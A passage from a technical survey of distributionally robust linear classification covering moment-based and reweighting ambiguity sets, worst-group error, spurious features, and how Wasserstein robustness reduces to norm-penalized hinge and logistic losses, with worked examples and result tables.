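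One reply is to exclude the implausible distributions. The 2019 paper constrains the order of the probabilities of different regions. The Sinkhorn approach adds an entropy term to the transport cost, which spreads out the moved mass. The work on rare events also limits relative changes in probability. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) uses a generative model to keep the candidate distributions consistent with the original one, and *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) replaces the single radius with a vector of radii. All these restrictions require additional choices, and some make the computation harder. For linear classifiers, they may also rule out the simple knapsack solution. Raising the order of the ball is a milder restriction that penalizes long moves more heavily and keeps this solution.

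Another reply is that the worst-case error is an upper bound on the error under every distribution in the ball, including the plausible ones, so the worst distribution doesn't have to be realistic. If it is implausible, the bound is loose but still holds. For the zero-one loss, there is also a reason to use the resulting classifier that involves only the observed data. By the CVaR theorem, the classifier maximizes the average distance from misclassification over the most vulnerable part of those data.

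I think this second reply justifies using the classifier at moderate radii. But the classifier's worst-case error, 35% in the four-point example, is still a poor forecast of its error after an ordinary shift in the data. The reply also fails at large radii, where guarding against extreme distributions produces a classifier that ignores its input.

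## Distributions described by moments, reweighting or groups

A Wasserstein ball limits how far the adversary can move probability mass. Other methods fix the mean and covariance of each class, or let the adversary change only the weights of existing points or only the proportions of known groups. The choice of constraint determines which properties give a linear classifier a low worst-case error.

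### Fixed means and covariances

*Minimax Probability Machine* (Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues) assumes that the learner knows only the mean and covariance matrix of each class. The adversary can choose any distribution with those moments.

Consider the margins of one class. For label +1 they have mean m = w·μ₊ + b and standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣ₊w), where μ₊ and Σ₊ are the mean and covariance of the class. Suppose that m is positive, and let κ = m/s. If a point has margin M ≤ 0, then (m − M + u)² ≥ (m + u)² for every u ≥ 0. The ratio of these squares is therefore at least 1 for every misclassified point, and it is never negative for the others. Averaging it over the class gives

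error ≤ (s² + u²)/(m + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = s²/m, where it equals s²/(m² + s²). This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. The adversary can reach the bound by putting a fraction 1/(1 + κ²) of the class at margin zero and the rest at margin m + s²/m, which preserves both the mean and the variance. Hence

worst-case error = 1/(1 + κ²).

In the balanced Gaussian example with ‖μ‖₂ = 2, the classifier with w = μ and b = 0 has κ = 2 in both classes. Its worst-case error is 20%, compared with 2.3% for Gaussian data. The adversary puts 20% of each class on the boundary and 80% at a distance of 2.5. To guarantee an error of at most 1%, κ would have to be 9.95, whereas 2.33 is enough for Gaussian data.

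The minimax probability machine chooses the w and b that minimize the larger of the two classes' worst-case errors. Both classes reach a given κ if

w·μ₊ + b ≥ κ√(wᵀΣ₊w) and −(w·μ₋ + b) ≥ κ√(wᵀΣ₋w).

Adding the two conditions eliminates b. If we scale w so that w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1, the largest possible κ is 1/(√(wᵀΣ₊w) + √(wᵀΣ₋w)), so the learner minimizes the sum of the two square roots. Each root is the Euclidean length of a linear function of w, which makes the minimization a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem. Solving it takes about as much computation as training a support vector machine.

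The best boundary lies the same number of standard deviations from both class means. Suppose one class on a line has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the other has mean −2 and standard deviation 1.5. The boundary is then at 1, two standard deviations from each mean, and the worst-case error is again 20%.

Lanckriet and colleagues also point out that assuming Gaussian classes gives the same boundary. The error of a class is then Φ(−κ), which also falls as κ rises, so the learner still maximizes κ. Guarding against every distribution with the given moments therefore changes the predicted error but not the classifier. The table compares the machine's guaranteed accuracy on five data sets with its test accuracy. The middle column gives the accuracy for Gaussian classes, calculated from the κ that corresponds to the guarantee.

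| Data set | Guaranteed | Gaussian classes | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2% | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 90.5% | 85.4% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 90.1% | 75.1% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% |

The guarantee held on every data set but was usually far too pessimistic. For the diabetes data, it was worse than the 50% of a coin flip. The Gaussian prediction was closer on every data set except sonar, but always too optimistic. The machine beat a linear support vector machine on three of the five data sets and lost on ionosphere and sonar.

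The guarantee also requires the true moments, which the learner has to estimate. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) allows for errors in these estimates by modifying the input data. *The minimum error minimax probability machine* generalizes the method and includes a biased version for problems where one class matters more.

*Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez, 2025) presents a more recent, related method that does not use covariances. It requires only that the average value of each feature, computed separately for each label, lies within a tolerance of its estimate. The learner solves a linear program whose minimum value bounds the error under every distribution that meets this requirement. The tolerances become an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, so the solution often uses only some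 of the features. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of classes, but the paper's algorithm adds them only as needed and ran about 100 times faster on problems with many classes.

### Chance constraints on single points

The same inequality can protect individual training points whose features are uncertain. A chance-constrained support vector machine requires each point to have a margin above 1 − ξᵢ with probability at least 1 − η, where ξᵢ is the slack from the soft-margin problem. Suppose that the features of point i have mean xᵢ and covariance σ²I, and that the constraint must hold for every distribution with these moments. The Chebyshev inequality turns it into

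yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − κσ‖w‖₂ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, where κ = √((1 − η)/η).

The left-hand side is the worst-case margin with a Euclidean budget of κσ. Tolerating a failure probability of 10% therefore has the same effect as a budget of 3σ. If the noise were known to be Gaussian, 1.28σ would be enough.

*Globalized distributionally robust chance-constrained support vector machine based on core sets* (Li, Bao and Xing, 2025) reviews methods of this kind and notes that Bernstein bounds give less conservative cone programs. *Tight Bound for Sum of Heterogeneous Random Variables* (2022) derives another alternative to the Chebyshev bound for independent noise. Li and colleagues use one constraint per class instead of one per point, so the number of constraints does not grow with the sample. They warn that a set defined only by means and covariances may contain too many unrealistic distributions. To exclude some of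 these, they also limit the expected distance of the data from chosen regions near the likely boundary.

### Reweighting the data

An adversary restricted to reweighting can make some points more common and others rarer, but can't move any of them. Let r(x, y) be the factor by which the probability of a point changes. An f-divergence ball of radius ε contains the distributions for which

E[f(r)] ≤ ε, E[r] = 1 and r ≥ 0,

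where the expectations are over P, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the χ² divergence, and f(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Under the zero-one loss, only the total weight of the misclassified points matters. The adversary can therefore give all misclassified points one common factor r₁ and all correctly classified points another, r₀. Replacing unequal factors by their average within each of these sets leaves the error unchanged and, because f is convex, never increases the divergence. If the average error is p, the constraint pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀ = 1 determines r₀. For the χ² divergence the budget then becomes

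p(r₁ − 1)²/(1 − p) ≤ ε.

Solving for the largest r₁ and multiplying by p gives

worst-case error = p + √(εp(1 − p)),

as long as p is at most 1/(1 + ε). For larger p the adversary can remove all the correctly classified points, and the worst-case error is 100%. With p = 5% and ε = 0.1, the adversary multiplies the weight of the errors by 2.38 and that of the other points by 0.93. The worst-case error is 11.9%.

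The parameters w and b affect this formula only through p. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for every f-divergence the worst-case error increases with the average error until the worst-case error reaches 100%. The adversary changes the example weights to raise the share of errors above p. When p is larger, reaching a given share requires a smaller change, so the same budget allows a higher final share. If the lowest worst-case error is below 100%, the classifiers that attain it are exactly the ones with the lowest average error.

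The distances to the boundary have no influence. The two four-point classifiers in the previous section make no errors, so their worst-case error over any divergence ball is zero, although it was 35% and 33% over a Wasserstein ball with ε = 0.1. Other reweighting sets have the same limitation. For example, if the adversary may multiply any weight by at most 1/α, the worst-case error is p/α or 100%, whichever is smaller.

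With a surrogate loss, reweighting changes the solution because the adversary puts more weight on points with larger losses. For a Kullback–Leibler ball, the adversary multiplies the weight of a point with loss ℓ by a factor proportional to e^(ℓ/γ), where γ depends on the radius. Suppose γ = 1 and the learner uses the logistic loss. At margin m, this loss has a slope of size 1/(1 + e^m), and the adversary's factor is proportional to 1 + e^(−m). Their product is proportional to e^(−m), the size of the slope of the exponential loss. Reweighted training therefore has the same solution as ordinary training with the exponential loss.

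Hu and colleagues proved a general version of this result, in which reweighting has the same effect as replacing the surrogate with a steeper one. A steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers. The logistic loss is about twice as steep at margin −5 as at margin 0, while the exponential loss is 148 times as steep. The reweighted classifier has a lower worst-case surrogate loss, but does not necessarily make fewer errors. In experiments with linear models, reweighted training gave a higher average error than ordinary training on all eight data sets. The theorem implies that its worst-case error was no lower either.

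Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, likewise concludes that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the data distribution shifts. On separable data, it may not change the final classifier, for reasons that depend on the training algorithm.

### Worst-group error

Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to the adversary's freedom to choose a separate weight for each point. They propose dividing the data into groups, for example by hospital, and requiring the same weight for every point in a group. The adversary can then change only the proportions of the groups.

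If those proportions can change without limit, the worst case puts all the data in the group with the highest error. A classifier's worst-group error is therefore

max over groups g of P_g[y(w·x + b) ≤ 0],

where P_g is the distribution within group g. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the corresponding maximum for a surrogate loss.

A standard example is Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The background is a spurious feature because it usually agrees with the label but does not determine it. Wang, Pan and Wang describe such data with a Gaussian model in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026). The core feature always has mean yμ₁. The spurious feature has mean yμ₂ with probability ζ and −yμ₂ otherwise, which divides the data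 into a majority and a minority group.

When μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2, both features have variance 1, and ζ = 0.95, weights proportional to (1, 0.89) give the lowest average error of any linear classifier.

| Classifier | Average error | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (1, 0.89) | 5.4% | 1.9% | 72% |
| Core feature only | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The classifier that uses only the core feature has the lowest worst-group error, because any weight on the spurious feature increases the error on one of the groups. It also has lower overall error than the classifier with weights (1, 0.89) once the minority group makes up more than 20% of the data. By the calculation above, an adversary limited to a χ² ball of radius 0.1 on the group proportions can raise the minority's share from 5% to only 11.9%. This raises the error of the classifier with weights (1, 0.89) to only 10.2%,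 which would not justify switching to the core-only classifier.

In this setting the robust classifier can differ from the one with the lowest average error. Hu and colleagues repeated their experiments with an adversary who could change only the class proportions. Training against this adversary reduced the worst-case error on seven of the eight data sets. On a census data set, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the average error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%.

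*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that Group DRO needs group labels for all training and validation data, and that it can still produce a classifier as biased as one from ordinary training. Large networks can also fit every group's training data perfectly and still fail on new data from the worst group. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarizes research from 2019 which found that Group DRO works well for such networks only with strong regularization.

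### Adversarial perturbations and group shifts

Training against small perturbations can make a classifier rely more on a spurious feature. Suppose a spurious feature x₂ always equals the core feature x₁ in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) then give identical scores. Under an ℓ2 budget, their dual norms are 1 and 0.71, so splitting the weight between the features increases the worst-case margin. The advantage is larger under an ℓ1 budget, where the dual norms are 1 and 0.5, and disappears under an ℓ∞ budget, where both are 1. But if x₂ = 3x₁, the weights (0, ⅓) give the same scores as (1, 0), and their dual norm under an ℓ∞ budget is only ⅓. Robust training then favors using the spurious feature alone.

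In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training with ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations increased the weight on spurious features in linear regression with Gaussian features. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. When the correlation between the features changed, performance dropped more for models that used the spurious features than for models restricted to the core features. They also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers, which relied more on backgrounds than ordinary classifiers did.

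Wang and colleagues showed that the opposite effect can also occur. To make the problem tractable, they fit the best linear classifier to clean data, shifted every point by ε in the direction that most reduced its margin, and fit another classifier to the shifted data. They compared the two classifiers on clean data in which all groups were equally common.

With ε = 0.01, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations reduced this balanced accuracy when the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes better than the core feature. However, ℓ∞ perturbations increased it in many cases where the correlation was moderate, and also when the correlation was strong but the core feature separated the classes better.

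The example above shows both outcomes for an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1. When the core feature has a mean of 1 and the spurious feature has a mean of 2, fitting to perturbed data raises the minority group's error from 72% to 83%. When the means are swapped, it lowers that error from 5.9% to 5.6%. This is partly because the perturbation weakens the feature with the smaller mean proportionally more, removing 10% of a mean of 1 but only 5% of a mean of 2.

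Wang and colleagues obtained similar results when they recomputed the perturbations at every training step. But their experiments used only synthetic data with two features, and balanced accuracy can be high even when performance in the worst group is poor.

### Shifts within groups

Group DRO assumes that the distribution inside each group stays the same. A small group may represent its own population poorly, and increasing its weight does not add the missing cases, as *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes. Dividing the data by several spurious features at once makes the groups even smaller.

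Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested how much this matters for neural networks. One task was to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. They included only blond men without glasses in the training set and only blond men with glasses in the test set, and left the other groups unchanged. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%. In a similar experiment on a colored version of MNIST, rotating the minority group's digits reduced it from 73.1% to 65.9%.

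Reweighting the training photographs could not have helped, since none of the blond men in them wore glasses. Jo and colleagues instead surround each group's distribution with a Wasserstein ball of order ∞ and let the group proportions vary freely. The radius ε_g is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training points in the group, so smaller groups receive more protection. For a linear classifier and the zero-one loss, this combines worst-group error with robust error:

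worst-case error = max over g of P_g[y(w·x + b) ≤ ε_g‖w‖_*].

In the networks, the method applies the perturbations to the input of the final linear layer and minimizes a surrogate loss. It raised worst-group accuracy on the shifted celebrity photographs to 72.1%, still well below the 90.4% it reached on the original data.

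## Convex surrogate losses and their equivalence to regularization

Worst-case error is at least as hard to minimize as average error, because both count mistakes with the zero-one loss. If the learner uses a convex surrogate instead, the adversary's best attack still has an exact formula, and training becomes a single convex minimization problem. For some adversaries, this problem is the same as the regularized training practitioners already use.

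### The loss at the worst-case margin

Let φ(m) be a loss that never rises as the margin m grows, such as the hinge, logistic or exponential loss. A per-point budget ε lets the adversary lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖_*, so the highest loss is the loss at the worst-case margin:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = φ(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_*).

The learner's min-max problem then becomes an ordinary minimization:

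min over w, b of (1/n) Σᵢ φ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε‖w‖_*).

If φ is convex, so is this objective, because the loss for any fixed perturbation is convex in w and b, and the pointwise maximum of convex functions is convex.

The formula requires a loss that never increases as the margin grows. The squared loss (1 − m)², from fitting the labels by least squares, increases above margin 1. Its worst-case value is (|1 − m| + ε‖w‖_*)², and at a point with margin 3 the adversary does the most damage by raising the margin. The objective is still convex.

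Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, derive the programs that a solver needs. For the hinge loss, the learner minimizes the average slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 subject to

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε‖w‖_* ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

The norm of the perturbations determines the type of optimization problem. Under an ℓ∞ budget, replacing each |wⱼ| in the dual norm with a new variable uⱼ, where −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ, gives a linear program. Under an ℓ1 budget, a single new variable t with −t ≤ wⱼ ≤ t for every j also gives a linear program. An ℓ2 budget gives a second-order cone program, as does the minimax probability machine. For the logistic loss, gradient and Newton methods work under an ℓ2 budget. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets the dual norm has kinks, so training requires subgradient methods or the same extra variables.

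### Shifted and penalized losses

Two objectives with the hinge loss look similar and are easy to confuse:

shifted hinge = (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + ε‖w‖_*)

penalized hinge = (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + ε‖w‖_*

The shifted hinge is the worst-case loss when the adversary can move each point by up to ε. The penalized hinge corresponds to an adversary who can divide a total movement of nε among the n points in any way. The table compares the two losses for four points when ε‖w‖_* = 0.5.

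| Margin before the attack | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hinge | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.625 |
| Per-point budget (shifted) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Shared budget (penalized) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.125 |

With a per-point budget, the adversary gains nothing at the point with margin 3, because lowering that margin to 2.5 leaves the hinge loss at zero. With a shared budget, the adversary can use the whole budget on the misclassified point, which lowers its margin by 4·0.5 = 2 and raises its loss by the same amount. The shifted hinge is never larger than the penalized hinge, and the two are equal only when no margin exceeds 1 (or when ε‖w‖_* = 0).

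The objectives can also select different classifiers. Suppose the points (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) have labels +1 and −1, and the Euclidean budget is 0.5. The weights (1.2, 1.6) give both points margin 2 and worst-case margin 1, so the shifted hinge is zero. It is also zero for sufficiently long weights in any other direction that keeps both points on the correct side of the boundary and more than 0.5 from it. The penalized hinge, however, has a single minimizer, w = (0.8, 0.4) and b = 0, which is the maximum-margin classifier.

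For the logistic loss, Bertsimas and colleagues compare the objectives by expanding the shifted one for small ε:

shifted logistic ≈ mean logistic loss + ε‖w‖_* · (1/n) Σᵢ 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)).

The last factor is the average probability the model assigns to the wrong label. It is 0.36 for the four margins above, so a per-point adversary adds only about a third of the full penalty. As the classifier becomes more confident on its training data, the factor shrinks toward zero.

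### The theorem for shared budgets

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that a perturbation budget shared across the training points leads to the penalized hinge loss. They start from a set N₀ of allowed perturbations δ for one point, such as a ball of radius c. N₀ must contain zero, and the largest value of w·δ over N₀ must be finite and the same for w and −w.

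They then define an aggregate uncertainty set, the combinations of perturbations that the adversary may apply to the whole sample. The set must let the adversary move any one point by any perturbation in N₀ and leave the others unchanged. At most, it may let the adversary move each point i by αᵢδᵢ, where every δᵢ is in N₀ and the shares αᵢ ≥ 0 sum to 1. Two examples are a limit on total movement, Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c, and a rule that only one point may move, by up to c.

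If no linear classifier separates the data, every aggregate set built from N₀ gives the same worst case:

worst total hinge loss = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + max over δ in N₀ of w·δ.

For a ball of radius c, the last term is c‖w‖_*. Setting c = nε and dividing by n gives the penalized hinge. The equality holds for each w and b, so adding any function of w and b to both sides preserves it.

The proof first shows that the right-hand side is an upper bound. A point's hinge loss cannot rise by more than its margin falls, and because the shares add up to 1, the margins together fall by at most the maximum of w·δ over N₀. The proof then shows that the adversary can reach this bound when the data are non-separable. Every classifier then gets some point wrong, and that point's hinge loss rises by exactly as much as its margin falls, so the adversary reaches the bound by putting the whole perturbation on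 that point.

On separable data the second step can fail. Suppose the data are the points 1 and −1 on a line, with labels +1 and −1, and the classifier is w = 3, b = 0, so both margins are 3. With ε = 0.2 the total budget is 0.4, so the adversary can lower one margin by at most 1.2, to 1.8. The hinge loss stays at zero, but the penalized hinge is 0.2·3 = 0.6. The minimizers also differ, since every w ≥ 5/3 with b = 0 has zero worst-case loss against this adversary, while the penalized hinge has its minimum at w = 1. The penalized hinge is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as Xu and colleagues point out for kernel methods, where some common feature maps always make the data separable.

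Xu and colleagues describe per-point budgets as overly conservative, yet the shifted hinge in the table was smaller than the penalized one. The two comparisons use different perturbation sets. A per-point set that contains every perturbation with total movement c must let each of the n points move by c, for a total of nc. If both adversaries instead have the same average budget, the per-point adversary is weaker. The formula for the shifted hinge and the theorem for shared budgets therefore involve different adversaries and give different objectives, although Bertsimas and colleagues call them equivalent.

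### Moving a small fraction of the mass far away

The separability condition disappears if the adversary can split the probability mass of a training point. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, study the worst expected loss over a Wasserstein ball of order 1. If labels are fixed and inputs can take any value, they find for the hinge and logistic losses that

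worst expected loss = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(mᵢ) + ε‖w‖_*,

on separable and non-separable data alike. For another convex loss, the penalty is also multiplied by the steepest slope of φ.

To see why, suppose the adversary takes a small fraction η of the total mass from any training point and moves it a distance ε/η in the most harmful direction, which uses the whole average budget ε. The margin of the moved mass falls by ε‖w‖_*/η, so for small enough η its hinge loss becomes 1 − m + ε‖w‖_*/η. The moved mass therefore contributes ε‖w‖_* + η(1 − m) to the average loss, which approaches ε‖w‖_* as η shrinks. No plan can do better, because moving mass a distance s raises its loss by at most s‖w‖_*.

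In the example with w = 3, moving 1% of the mass by 20 units raises the expected hinge loss from 0 to 0.58. Moving a smaller fraction proportionally farther brings the loss closer to 0.6, but no distribution in the ball reaches that value.

The logistic loss needs this kind of move even on non-separable data, because its slope approaches 1 in magnitude only as the margin goes to −∞. For the margins 3, 1, 0.5 and −1 with ε‖w‖_* = 0.5, the mean logistic loss is 0.537. A per-point adversary raises it to 0.737, and one who shares a budget across whole points raises it to 0.971. Only an adversary who can split points gets arbitrarily close to the penalized value, 1.037.

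The worst distributions for the hinge loss are very different from those for the zero-one loss, where the adversary moves mass only as far as the boundary. With the hinge loss, every extra unit of distance adds loss, so the adversary can maximize the expected loss by moving a tiny amount of mass very far. The penalty ε‖w‖_* therefore doesn't depend on how far the training points lie from the boundary.

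If inputs have a limited range, the mass can move only so far, and the penalty can overstate the worst-case loss. Suppose that x in the same example must stay between −1 and 1. The adversary then does best by moving 10% of the mass from one end to the other, which gives an expected hinge loss of 0.1·4 = 0.4 instead of 0.6. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give convex programs for the hinge loss that account for such limits, but these programs need additional variables for every training point.

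### More general conditions and higher orders

Chu, Lin and Toh (2024) show in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* that exact equivalence doesn't require convexity. They require two properties of the loss for some constant L. First, a move of any length s from a training point changes the loss by at most L·s. Second, from every training point, some move of length at least ε raises the loss at a rate as close to L as desired. The worst expected loss is then the mean loss plus εL. At each training point, the adversary moves a fraction ε/s of the mass by such a distance s, so the average distance moved is ε and the expected loss rises by almost εL.

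The requirement on the length matters for the ramp loss, which Chu and colleagues analyze in a rescaled form called the hard sigmoid. With a single training point of margin 0.5, the ramp loss is 0.5. The formula 0.5 + ε‖w‖_* gives the exact worst expected loss until ε‖w‖_* reaches 0.5. Beyond that, the worst expected loss stays at 1 because the ramp loss is capped.

For a ball of order 2, the corresponding result for the squared hinge loss is

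worst expected loss = (√(mean squared hinge loss) + ε‖w‖_*)².

The adversary moves each point by a distance proportional to its hinge loss. With a Wasserstein ball of order 1, the worst-case loss would be infinite, because the ball limits only the average distance points move and a squared loss grows faster than that distance.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect shared and per-point budgets for the squared loss. For every order p from 2 to ∞, they prove that the worst case equals the average of (|residual| + tᵢ‖w‖_*)² under the most harmful choice of individual budgets tᵢ ≥ 0, subject to

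((1/n) Σᵢ tᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε.

At p = ∞ every point has the same perturbation budget, as in adversarial training. At p = 2 the adversary perturbs points with large residuals more. Their result also covers a linear classifier fitted to ±1 labels by least squares, where the absolute residual is |1 − m|. For the four margins above and ε‖w‖_* = 0.5, the worst-case squared loss is 3.44 at p = ∞ and 3.75 at p = 2.

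### The cost of flipping a label

The equivalence with a norm penalty assumes that every label is correct. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues argue that this is rarely realistic, and let the adversary flip labels at a cost of κ per unit of mass. The worst expected loss then becomes

min over λ ≥ ‖w‖_* of { ελ + (1/n) Σᵢ max(φ(mᵢ), φ(−mᵢ) − κλ) }

for a loss whose steepest slope is 1. If κ is infinite, the second term in the maximum disappears, the best λ is ‖w‖_*, and the norm penalty returns.

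With the logistic loss, flipping a label raises the loss by exactly m, since φ(−m) − φ(m) = m. The adversary gains m/κ per unit of budget from a flip and at most ‖w‖_* from moving the input, so flipping is better only for points whose distance to misclassification exceeds κ. Relabeling raises the loss most at confidently classified points, which are hard to attack by moving them.

Suppose ‖w‖_* = 1, ε = 0.5 and κ = 2 in the four-point example. The budget is just enough to flip one label, and flipping the point with margin 3 adds 3/4 to the mean logistic loss. The worst-case expected loss is 1.287, versus 1.037 with fixed labels. A finite κ thus discourages the learner from giving any point an extremely large margin.

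Bertsimas and colleagues study a related adversary who may flip at most Γ of the n labels but can't move inputs. The worst total loss is

min over q ≥ 0 of { Γq + Σᵢ max(φ(mᵢ), φ(−mᵢ) − q) }.

For the hinge loss, an ordinary linear program suffices, because every term in the formula is a maximum of linear functions of w, b and q. They instead formulate the problem as a mixed-integer program, which can be much harder to solve.

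### Choosing a penalty, and what it does not protect against

Under this equivalence, the choice of penalty determines which input changes the classifier is protected against. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights protects against changes of up to a fixed size in every feature, while an ℓ∞ penalty protects against changes whose absolute values have a limited sum across features. The usual ℓ2 penalty protects against changes of limited Euclidean length, which is appropriate when all directions are equally plausible.

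If some features are noisier than others, the penalty should be larger for their weights. When feature j typically varies by sⱼ and we measure a perturbation by √(Σⱼ(δⱼ/sⱼ)²), the penalty is the dual norm, √(Σⱼ(sⱼwⱼ)²). Dividing each feature by sⱼ before training with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty has the same effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason rescaling features often improves classifiers.

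They also propose ways to set the strength of the penalty using what is known about the noise. If the total disturbance of the training points is at most c with probability 95%, then the penalized total hinge loss with that c bounds the total hinge loss on the disturbed points with the same probability. If the learner has a prior distribution over the total disturbance, it can set c to the expected disturbance, because the objective is linear in c. If nothing is known about the noise, they suggest splitting the training sample in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other.

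The standard soft-margin support vector machine penalizes the squared norm, so its objective is not the worst-case loss for any Wasserstein ball of this kind. Its solutions still solve the unsquared problem, but the radius depends on the data, so users can't calculate it from λ before training. If minimizing Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + λ‖w‖₂² gives nonzero weights w, the same classifier minimizes the penalized hinge loss with ε = 2λ‖w‖₂/n.

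The penalized loss bounds the worst-case loss under a per-point budget ε, because an adversary with a shared budget can cause at least as much loss as one with a per-point budget. But neither form of the penalty guarantees robustness under the per-point budget, because the bound applies to the surrogate loss, and the classifier that minimizes the penalized loss need not have the lowest robust error.

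The penalized logistic loss can also be more conservative than necessary. Suppose the classes are equally common, with means μ₊ and μ₋. Comparing slopes at w = 0 shows that both hinge objectives and the shifted logistic loss are minimized at w = 0 once ε reaches ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖. The penalized logistic loss is minimized there at half that radius, because the loss has slope ½ at margin zero but the adversary can obtain a slope of almost 1 by moving mass far away. In the Gaussian example with ‖μ‖₂ = 2, the penalized logistic classifier ignores its input for every ε ≥ 1, while the classifiers from the other three objectives still depend on the input until ε reaches 2.

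Xu and colleagues go further and argue that regularized support vector machines generalize because they are robust. They treat test points as perturbed training points and prove that, if the sample is large enough, nearly every test point can be paired with a training point of the same label within a distance c. This proves consistency but is of little use for samples of realistic size. The proof divides the input space into cells of side c/√d. For ten features between 0 and 1 and c = 0.1, there are about 10¹⁵ cells per label, and the bound on the probability of poor matching is informative only for more than 10¹⁶ training points. The bound from the first section has no such dependence on the number of features.

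Several earlier methods made a regularized support vector machine robust to perturbations of its inputs, which can add the same protection twice. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that the regularizer already provides robustness, so they derive the shifted hinge loss from the plain one.

### Algorithms and their speed

If labels are fixed, any program for norm-penalized logistic regression or support vector machines can solve the training problem with a Wasserstein ball. A finite label cost κ makes the objective more complicated. General-purpose solvers can handle it, but they become slow on large samples.

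Li, Huang and So (2019), in *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, developed a faster method for this case. They prove that the best λ is at most 0.2785/ε, so a one-dimensional search over a known interval can find it. For each λ, the method treats the weights and margins as separate variables and updates them in turn, while a further set of variables gradually forces them to agree. With a fixed penalty parameter, the gap to the lowest objective value shrinks at least as fast as 1/K, where K is the number of iterations.

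The table compares its running time with that of the interior-point solver used in earlier work. The first row uses synthetic data, and the other rows use subsets of a census data set with 123 features.

| Training points | Features | General solver | New method | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,165 s | 1.4 s | 852 |
| 1,605 | 123 | 25.6 s | 2.9 s | 9 |
| 32,561 | 123 | 2,993 s | 7.1 s | 423 |

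Li and colleagues also measured ordinary test accuracy on ten tasks, two with census data and eight with pairs of handwritten digits. Robust training with a finite label cost was the most accurate on all ten, but its advantage over norm-penalized logistic regression was only 0.06 to 0.36 percentage points. For example, accuracy in telling 5s from 9s was 97.21% without regularization, 98.11% with a norm penalty and 98.47% with the robust method.

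### Robust training and ordinary accuracy

Bertsimas and colleagues tested more systematically whether robust training improves accuracy when nobody attacks the test data. In a synthetic experiment, they drew 25 points from each of two Gaussian classes in the plane and added ten outliers with random labels. They tuned each method on a quarter of these points and measured its error on 10,000 new points without outliers. The table shows the average error over 2,000 repetitions.

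| Training method | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 2.57% | 2.72% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 2.64% | 2.69% |
| Robust to changed features | 2.52% | 2.70% |
| Robust to flipped labels | 2.40% | 2.45% |
| Robust to both | 2.36% | 2.44% |

No classifier can achieve an error below about 1.7% on these Gaussian classes. Most of the improvement came from protection against flipped labels and little from protection against changed features, as one would expect when the contamination consists of randomly labeled points. The benefit was larger in unlucky samples. At the 90th percentile, the hinge classifier's error was 3.94% with an ℓ1 penalty and 3.33% with both kinds of robustness.

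Bertsimas and colleagues then used 75 real data sets from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository. Robust training improved the test accuracy of unregularized support vector machines and logistic regression on most of them. The gains were greatest on problems with many features and on classes that are hard to separate. From these results, they derived a simple rule for predicting when robustness would help substantially. Where the rule applied, the average gains in accuracy were as follows:

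| Compared with | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Regularized training | 2.1% | 1.2% |

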